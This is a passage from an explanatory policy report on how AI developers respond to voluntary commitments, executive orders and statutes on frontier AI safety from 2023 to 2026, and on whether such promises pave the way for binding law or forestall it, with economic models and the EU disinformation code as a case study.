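# How AI companies respond to government safety rules, and how their responses shape later law

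## What governments have asked of AI companies and how companies can respond

Since 2023, governments have pressed the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to test their systems for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report the test results to officials. In the United States, companies first made promises at the White House, and President Joe Biden issued an executive order within months. The European Union later passed a law with penalties, and California, New York and Illinois then passed their own. Most of these measures concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and the few companies that build them.

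The companies' responses matter because their promises can affect later law. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a law firm's note on the first promises, said they might guide future regulation or might forestall it, since Congress would feel less urgency if companies were behaving well voluntarily. People now hold roughly three views of voluntary measures. Some think they prepare the way for law. Others think they take the place of law, and that companies offer them for that reason. A third group thinks they make most of the law unnecessary.

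### Promises, orders and statutes

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government, with no built-in penalty for breaking it. It applies only to the companies that sign. Breaking it can still have legal consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's analysis, found no enforcement terms in the 2023 announcement but pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has sometimes treated a company's failure to honor its public statements as one. It would have to choose to pursue the breach and show that the company's conduct contradicted its words, which would be hard when the words are as loose as "work toward information sharing".

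An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power Congress has delegated. Most orders govern officials and affect private parties only indirectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. A company therefore has to obey an order only if an existing statute allows the government to demand something of it, and that statute must also provide for any penalty.

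A president can issue an executive order quickly, without waiting for Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) follows one example through four presidencies. In 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

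A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public body can punish violations. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Agencies can also write binding regulations under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. Undoing a statute takes a new vote of the legislature or a court ruling.

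### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21 seven companies came to the White House to make public promises: those four and Amazon, Inflection and Meta. The fact sheet for the day survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The signatories promised to:

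1. "red-team" their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards, through a forum that they would found or join;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, without which nobody can run the model) by limiting staff access and watching for insider threats;
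4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and effects on fairness;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

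Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. For example, an outsider can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but nobody can say when a company has done enough about cancer.

Promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, and the July text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 for comparison. When the companies signed, these promises therefore applied to no model the public could use.

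Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The change made sense because a business-software firm may never build the most powerful model in the world, so it could have signed the July text and had almost no obligations for its own models. But the revision also added softer language. Red-teaming now had to be consistent with "contractual obligations", and companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

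In both versions, the companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Biden administration openly wanted such regulations. It called the July commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and in September the White House described them as a "bridge to government action".

The White House did not arrange for anyone to check the companies' promises in the meantime. On the day they were announced, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the promises of outside oversight did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, also found no mechanism for monitoring the promises or telling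 the public about progress. They found the wording so vague that they had to devise their own tests of whether a company had complied.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of its AI safety provisions directed agencies to work on guidelines, studies and plans, but Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to reach private companies directly. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, described the Act as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense.

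President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined these as broadly trained, widely applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

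Companies had to report their training activities and plans, the results of red-team tests, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Dangerous capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so the drafters used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Until the Commerce Department chose a better criterion, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data center with fast internal connections. At that speed, a cluster would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26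 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they don't reach the theoretical maximum.

Section 4.2 of Biden's AI executive order required companies to report information to the government, but it set no safety standard for their models. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) reports that Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, said regulators wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". Yet a company that reported alarming test results had complied with section 4.2, which gave officials no power to hold the model back.

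The White House announced in January 2024 that it had invoked the Defense Production Act, and the Department of Commerce later confirmed that companies had notified it of red-team results and of plans to train powerful models. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and industrial security, tried to give the reporting duty a firmer legal basis with a draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the proposed terms, which included quarterly notices covering plans for the next six months, the same 10^26 threshold for models, and follow-up questions from the bureau. The bureau never finalized the rule.

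President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 revoked items and required senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders. The promises of 2023 had no legal force, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid them, so they outlasted the order, at least on paper.

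### The Seoul commitments

The next large set of promises came on May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organizations had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, two organizations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others had joined by February 2025.

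AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text of the commitments. One paragraph repeats the eight White House promises almost item for item as "current best practices". The commitments also added a safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each signatory promised to publish one before the next summit, in France. The company had to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it.

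That last promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 texts, in which no company committed to holding a model back. How much it restricts a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets itself with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Signatories may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why, and may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

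### The main measures, 2023 to 2026

Trump has since issued his own AI orders. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticized state AI laws and called for a national framework. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as stopping short of formal licensing. Meanwhile, binding rules accumulated elsewhere.

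| Date | Measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments; nine more join by July 2024 | Voluntary |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 creates a reporting duty above 10^26 operations | Executive order |
| November 2023 | At the Bletchley summit in Britain, leading developers agree to government testing before release | Voluntary |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen organizations accept the Seoul commitments | Voluntary |
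| August 1, 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with duties phased in over several years | Statute |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give a US standards agency access to major new models | Voluntary |
| September 11, 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes quarterly reports from frontier developers | Draft regulation |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
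| July 2025 | The EU publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, tied to a statute |
| September 29, 2025 | California enacts SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Statute |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 calls for a national framework | Executive order |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Statute |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government 30 days with new models | Executive order, voluntary for companies |
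| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 | Statute |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission gains power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Statute |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the 2026 accord) | Voluntary |

### Who responds, and in what ways

These measures usually target frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google and Meta also build frontier models, but like Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and other large technology firms, they earn their income mostly from advertising, cloud computing, chips or software. A rule that suits a developer can fit these firms badly. For example, Wang and colleagues note that several signatories promised to protect model weights although they largely do not develop models. Investors such as the venture capital firm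 Andreessen Horowitz hold stakes in many young AI companies, so they care about rules that might apply to start-ups.

Trade groups represent many companies before governments. Two that appear often in AI policy are the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and BSA, which represents business-software makers. Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, a narrower body, in July 2023, days after promising the White House that they would create or join such a group.

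Civil society groups and research institutes also respond, and their views differ. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called them a "valuable first step" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), though he too wanted binding regulations to follow.

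A company that faces a new measure, or the prospect of one, has a range of responses open to it:

- It can sign. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia put their names to the 2026 accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the wording that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces.
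- It can refuse, as Meta did in July 2025 when it declined to sign the EU's code of practice. A quieter course is to agree and then not deliver. Four developers accepted pre-release testing at Bletchley, and by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.
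- Public praise costs little. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed Executive Order 14110 as a critical step forward on the day Biden signed it.
- Comment letters go on the public record when an agency proposes a rule. CCIA (2024) answered the Commerce Department's draft by asking for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter.
- Private lobbying mostly stays out of sight. Time magazine obtained documents in 2023 showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act.
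- Some companies help to draft the text. In July 2024 Anthropic sent California legislators specific amendments to SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, and the bill's author adopted several of them before the governor vetoed it.
- Campaign spending works on who writes the next law. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers who included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
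- Lawsuits come last, once a law exists. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a statute that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

One company can respond in several of these ways at once, and its trade group may respond differently, partly because the group's members have different interests. A developer that already red-teams its models and publishes the results loses little when a law requires both, and it may gain because its rivals must then bear the same expense. A firm that rents out computing power or builds products on another company's model may see the same law as only paperwork. A group that represents both kinds of firm needs a position that most of its members can accept, and the members with the most to lose usually push hardest to shape it.

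A less innocent explanation is that companies publicly stand by their promises and leave the objections to their trade group. A company that has stood beside a president and promised to be careful damages its reputation if it then attacks a rule about being careful. Its trade group risks much less, because few members of the public have heard of it. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell this strategy from honest disagreement among members, because the group would send the same letter in either case.

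CCIA's 2024 letter fits either account. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to the group and had all signed the White House commitments. The group first expressed support for the Commerce Department's efforts, then asked it to loosen the rule. This request broke no promise, because the three companies had promised testing and published reports but had never promised the government quarterly filings.

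## The case for voluntary commitments as a first step toward law

Most people who defended the White House commitments in 2023 wanted laws as well. The officials who called the commitments a bridge also wrote in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they would keep pursuing bipartisan legislation.

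Several signatories presented the voluntary commitments as a first step toward law. VentureBeat reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection AI, called the announcement a "small but positive first step". In *The precautionary principle* (2023), Inflection said it hoped "comprehensive regulation" would follow and asked for one law immediately, a ban on chatbots in electioneering. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, Anna Makanju, the company's head of global affairs, said the commitments gave lawmakers "specific and concrete practices" to consider.

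Microsoft (2023) went furthest, publishing fourteen commitments of its own, including one to support a new regulator that would run a licensing regime for highly capable models. Developers above a threshold would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities and test each model at several points before release. Operators of AI data centers would also need licenses. In September 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that a regulatory framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley was a "strong and positive step" (Microsoft, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023).

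Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS wanted binding rules partly because of gaps in the voluntary commitments. The signatories had agreed to release model weights "only when intended", which he called a "gaping hole" because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version appeared online within a day.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, gave the fullest statement of the argument at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Combining Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* with what the companies have written, it goes roughly like this:

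1. Law takes years.
2. Companies can start acting on a promise at once.
3. Voluntary practice shows which safety measures work, so lawmakers make fewer mistakes.
4. Governments use the time to learn how to test models.
5. Once most leading firms follow a practice, it costs little to make it compulsory.
6. Firms that keep costly promises want their rivals bound too, so they come to support a law.

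Promises could do some good even if firms never came round to supporting a law. They just wouldn't be a step toward one.

### Starting before the law is ready

When the first seven companies signed the voluntary commitments, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding requirements to take time and the commitments to provide "some measure of accountability" until then. That forecast was fair, since California's SB 53, the earliest of the three state laws on frontier models, came into force two and a half years after the signing.

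The slow pace of lawmaking may also be a reason to start legislating sooner. Wildeford raises this problem himself. Airlines voluntarily adopted safety standards that later became the basis for federal aviation rules, but they had decades to do it. AI systems have gone from random guessing to superhuman performance on some tasks in two or three years. Supporters can reply that companies can make voluntary commitments while legislators work on bills, as Biden's officials intended. This works only if the commitments don't make legislators feel less urgency, and critics of voluntary measures argue that they do.

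Voluntary commitments also covered most of the relevant companies quickly. Tim Fist, another researcher at CNAS, observed that the seven signatories included most of the organizations able to build a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum began with only four of the seven. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing.

Some of the promises described what the companies were already doing, which a skeptic would say is why they could start at once. No company had to promise anything it disliked. Still, a written promise lets outsiders notice when a company stops. Wildeford thinks the threat of public anger and government action gives companies a real reason to keep their word, provided somebody is watching. But he also cites Google's 2018 pledge, made after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.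 Google dropped the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

### Learning what to require

Lawmakers can easily write a bad safety law for a technology that few people understand. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning, since a full environmental review under the act can take more than four or five years and delay the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. A voluntary trial might have revealed these delays before the requirements became law. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the 2023 promises on related grounds, saying that they help show that guardrails don't end innovation and that they teach organizations how to organize themselves to manage AI.

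Under voluntary commitments, companies choose which safety measures to try, so lawmakers may learn that red-teaming is affordable without learning whether it catches anything dangerous. Fist wanted some way for companies to prove that they had met a commitment, because a company can formally adopt security measures that are still far from adequate. Microsoft's text partly addressed this by saying that Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI would work on testing standards clear enough for third parties to check, and would report their progress to the White House at the end of 2023.

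AI also leaves less room to learn from failure. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but Wildeford doubts that society could recover in the same way from the worst AI accidents. That is a strong objection to waiting for a disaster before legislating. It matters less for procedural lessons, such as how long a test takes and who is competent to run it, because people can learn those without a disaster.

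Voluntary commitments also offer lessons for governments. The main US testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the federal government has resources no developer can match, including classified intelligence and expertise on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly. Under OpenAI's proposal, once CAISI had enough skill and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

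OpenAI set no date for compulsory testing to begin and did not specify who would decide that CAISI was ready, so the wait could be long. It also proposed that if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If Congress underfunded CAISI, testing could therefore be compulsory by law while hardly any tests took place. OpenAI argues that an agency should have the people and equipment for a job before it gets the job. That seems right, since the tests would otherwise be either slow or worthless, but a deadline for building up CAISI would make the promise of compulsory testing later much more believable.

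### Why promises might turn into law

In May 2026, OpenAI published a document showing how its existing safety practices corresponded to California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required (OpenAI, 2026).

A law that requires only what firms already do may achieve little. It would mainly hold firms to the practice when they are tempted to stop, and extend it to firms that never made the promise. Supporters may also underestimate the cost, because the same practice becomes more expensive when an auditor can examine it and a regulator can impose a fine.

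The last part of the argument is about competition. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if none did. A firm that keeps its promises pays for testing and loses time while a careless rival gets ahead. A law would remove the rival's advantage.

But dropping the promise is cheaper for a firm in that position. Support for law is therefore likely to come mainly from firms that expect the public, their staff or their customers to hold them to their promises. Such a firm might also favor rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

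### OpenAI's request for binding rules

OpenAI's June 2026 paper is the clearest example of a signatory asking for law. The company wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" and that democratic governments, not private companies, must ultimately set the rules. Its proposed federal law would require developers to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, protect unreleased weights and report serious incidents, duties that largely build on earlier promises. OpenAI also asked for annual independent audits, whistleblower protections and enforceable consequences for noncompliance, none of which appeared in the 2023 commitments.

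OpenAI called its method "reverse federalism" because states would try out rules first and Congress would then adopt what they have in common. Congress would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same frontier risks. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. On that point, OpenAI asked for less than Microsoft had in 2023, when Microsoft proposed a regulator that could refuse a license.

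The paper gives the first-step view some support, because OpenAI asked for penalties that would apply to itself rather than only praising regulation in general. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's paper appeared alongside a new White House executive order and a bipartisan draft bill, in the same week that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company that expected a federal law, and already faced several state laws, would have good reason to propose its own version even if it had never signed a voluntary commitment.

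### Enforcing a promise without a new law

A promise can have some legal force before any legislature acts, for example through the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive claims. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) explains how a case would work. The commission would start with what the company told the public, at the White House or on its own website. It would then compare the company's conduct with the overall impression those words gave a reasonable consumer, including anything they implied. The promises to test models and report their limitations were specific enough to enforce immediately.

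The commission has already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. State authorities have nearly identical powers and could act if the commission did not.

There are two obstacles besides loose wording. Most of the commission's privacy cases have ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to rule on how far the theory extends. Deception law also targets false statements, so a company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it is much harder to accuse of deception.

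The other route is a negligence lawsuit by someone whom an AI system has harmed. The court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, which judges often decide by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that promises could matter here because a safety practice can become the industry's best practice if many developers adopt it and experts agree that it is sensible. A developer that skipped it would then have trouble showing that it took reasonable care, even if it had never signed a commitment.

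This route is available only after someone has been harmed, and the victim must usually show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. The damages from a large enough disaster could also exceed what any company can pay. Both routes also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises few and vague. Companies did something similar when European regulators gave a voluntary code on disinformation more legal weight.

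### The EU code on disinformation

In 2018, online platforms and advertisers agreed to Europe's first Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary standards. The European Commission reviewed the results, found shortcomings and published guidance in May 2021 on how to fix them. Thirty-four signatories presented a stronger code in June 2022. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, it contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, on matters such as political advertising, fake accounts and cooperation with fact-checkers. It also included indicators for measuring progress. Each signatory still chose which commitments to accept.

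The drafters wrote the 2022 code to fit into the Digital Services Act, an EU statute that requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. The Act allows codes of conduct that spell out how to do this. *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) reports that the signatories themselves asked for an assessment of the code in October 2024. The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code's integration into the Act in February 2025, and the integration took effect on July 1.

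The code remains voluntary, and signatories may leave. But independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they accepted. Full adherence can count as evidence that a platform is reducing its risks as the Act requires. A platform that stays out has to show that it manages those risks in some other way. The European think tank interface noted in a policy brief that such a platform could face infringement proceedings and fines.

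Just before the conversion, the platforms cut back what they had promised. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the measures they accepted in 2022 with those they accepted in January 2025. The group is itself a signatory of the code. Adding up its figures for each company's services gives these totals:

| Company | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
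|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (three services) | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (three services) | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (four services) | 292 | 253 | −13% |

Overall, the platforms dropped 31% of the measures, and support for fact-checkers fell by 64%. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several commitments, and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. TikTok kept some fact-checking promises only on condition that similar services did the same.

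The coming audits probably explain part of the retreat, and politics may explain some of it. The Commission published the new lists two days after Trump returned to office, and earlier that month Meta had announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. X had already left the code after Elon Musk bought the company.

Evidence on what the code achieved is mixed. *Accountability in name only* (2026) compared the platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found the cooperation "more performative than substantive". Fact-checkers seldom learned whether their work had changed what a platform did. But the reports came from 2024 and early 2025, before the audits applied. The study also credits the Digital Services Act with sustaining fact-checking partnerships in Europe. Consistent with this, by mid-2026 Meta had still not introduced Community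 Notes, its user-written alternative to professional fact-checking, in the European Economic Area (Medienmanager, *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen*, 2026).

Enforcement has barely begun. In September 2026, after receiving a full year of reports, the Commission said it would hold talks with the platforms about their commitments, but gave no date. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading checkmarks and a faulty advertising archive, according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026). Alexandre Alaphilippe of EU DisinfoLab had earlier complained to Jahangir that the EU kept repeating a cycle of new codes, audits and revised codes (*The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025).

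The conversion was possible because EU legislators had already passed the Digital Services Act, which set a general duty, provided for codes and included penalties. The code supplied detail that the statute lacked, in a form auditors could check, and platforms had a reason to stay because leaving meant justifying another approach. The White House commitments had no such statute behind them in 2023. The code did not bring the Digital Services Act into being, so the European case shows only that promises can help fill in a law legislators have decided to pass, which is a narrower claim than many supporters make.

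### What the first-step view predicts

If voluntary commitments lead to law, we would expect companies to mostly keep them, including the ones that cost money or delay a release. Lawmakers can't learn much about what works from promises that companies ignore.

If voluntary commitments are a first step toward law, their terms should later appear in statutes at about their original strength or stronger. A law that requires a safety report but omits the model testing that companies promised would be weak support for this claim. So would a law that legislators would have written with the same terms even if companies had made no commitments.

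If voluntary commitments are a first step toward law, the companies that sign them should also support making them binding. The test is how they respond to specific bills with penalties, since almost any company can endorse regulation in general. Some bargaining over details would be normal, but it would count against this view if a signatory repeatedly opposed bills containing its own promises, or cut those promises back as a binding version came closer to passing.

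## The case that voluntary commitments delay or replace law

Many critics of voluntary AI commitments have said only that they are too weak. In 2023, EPIC asked for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". When Trump ordered voluntary model reviews in June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was glad that he had acknowledged a real threat but complained that the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", as Burg and Worcester (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. People who see voluntary commitments as a first step can agree with both criticisms, since they don't expect a first step to be enough.

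The more serious charge is that promises get in the way of law. A company facing a strict law offers a mild promise. Voters relax, officials have an achievement to point to, and the law comes years late in a form the company can live with, or never comes. This argument combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false:

1. Promises reduce the demand for law, because people who think companies are handling a problem put less effort into regulating it.
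2. Promises let companies define the problem, including which risks matter, how to test for them and what counts as passing.
3. Promises bind only the willing, so the most careless developer can stay out.

Critics already worried in 2023 about companies defining the problem. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies wanted to help develop the test "by which they will be graded". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected the commitments were vague because the companies would not have agreed to anything firmer.

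The worry that careless developers won't sign voluntary commitments is in tension with the worry that such commitments reduce demand for law. If the most reckless company refuses to sign, legislators have an obvious reason to act. Commitments are most likely to prevent a law when nearly every company signs, which leaves fewer companies uncommitted.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites the voluntary testing agreements that the US government made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 as a sign that officials were letting industry expertise lead. California was then considering SB 1047, which would have required documentation and reviews from the largest developers for a narrow class of models, and much of the tech industry fought it hard. A company could honestly prefer federal testing to a state law, so the episode doesn't establish the companies'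 motives, but it is what we would expect if they treated voluntary testing as a replacement for law.

### How a firm can forestall a law

Economists had a theory of this behavior long before the AI commitments. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) adapts research on how established firms keep rivals out of a market. In its model, the "rival" is the public, which "enters" by organizing to get a law. Because organizing is expensive, a firm can prevent this by restraining itself just enough that a law would add too little to justify the expense.

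A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why the public might not mind when voluntary measures replace a law. Suppose a law is worth 100 to consumers and a successful campaign for it costs them 60. They campaign, because they would come out 40 ahead. Now suppose the firm first takes voluntary measures worth 45 to them. The law would add only 55, which is less than the 60 the campaign costs, so they don't campaign and end up with 45 instead of 40.

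Suppose a law is worth *L* to people, campaigning for it costs them *C*, and the firm's voluntary measures are worth *v* to them. They will forgo the campaign only if *L* − *v* is less than *C*, or equivalently, if *v* is greater than *L* − *C*, their net gain from campaigning. The firm can therefore prevent a campaign only by leaving people better off than a campaign would, and it does so when this costs it less than the law would.

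Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, gave a plainer account in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in *Regulation*, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He thought industry self-regulation was unlikely to harm the public, because if it proved inadequate, activists could still use the resources they had saved to press for a law. His example was Responsible Care, the safety program that American chemical makers created after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. One of the program's main aims was to forestall government intervention, and the industry's trade group required its members to join.

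This comforting result depends on some strong assumptions:

- People know what the voluntary measures are worth. If consumers believe the measures are worth 45 when they are really worth 10, they stay home and lose 30 compared with campaigning.
- The firm keeps its word after the threat has passed, or the public notices quickly when it doesn't.
- A campaign later works as well as a campaign now. That fails if the harm is irreversible, or if the industry has meanwhile become richer and harder to beat.
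- The people who decide whether to campaign are the same people who bear the harm.

The 2023 White House commitments fit the first two assumptions poorly, because their wording was loose and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals when membership in conservation groups grew. The economists used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. The finding supports the idea that firms restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it is weaker evidence that their restraint then prevents one.

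Later models gave more cause for concern about delay. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Baron (2014), in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, modeled a divided legislature in which enough members can block any change to policies within a certain range. A firm in this model restrains itself only as far as the edge of that range, where no new law can pass, though pressure from activists can push it further.

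According to Baron, the more divided Congress is, the less a company has to promise. This would reflect poorly on the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, when Congress was split.

### When the public gains and when it loses

Whether a firm makes a voluntary promise also depends on how likely a law is. Suppose, in a second invented example, that a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, so the firm expects to pay 60. The firm could make a promise that costs 20 and cuts the chance of the law to 30%. If the law passes anyway, the work done to keep the promise counts toward compliance, leaving 80 to pay. With the promise, the firm expects to pay 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44, which is less than 60, so it signs.

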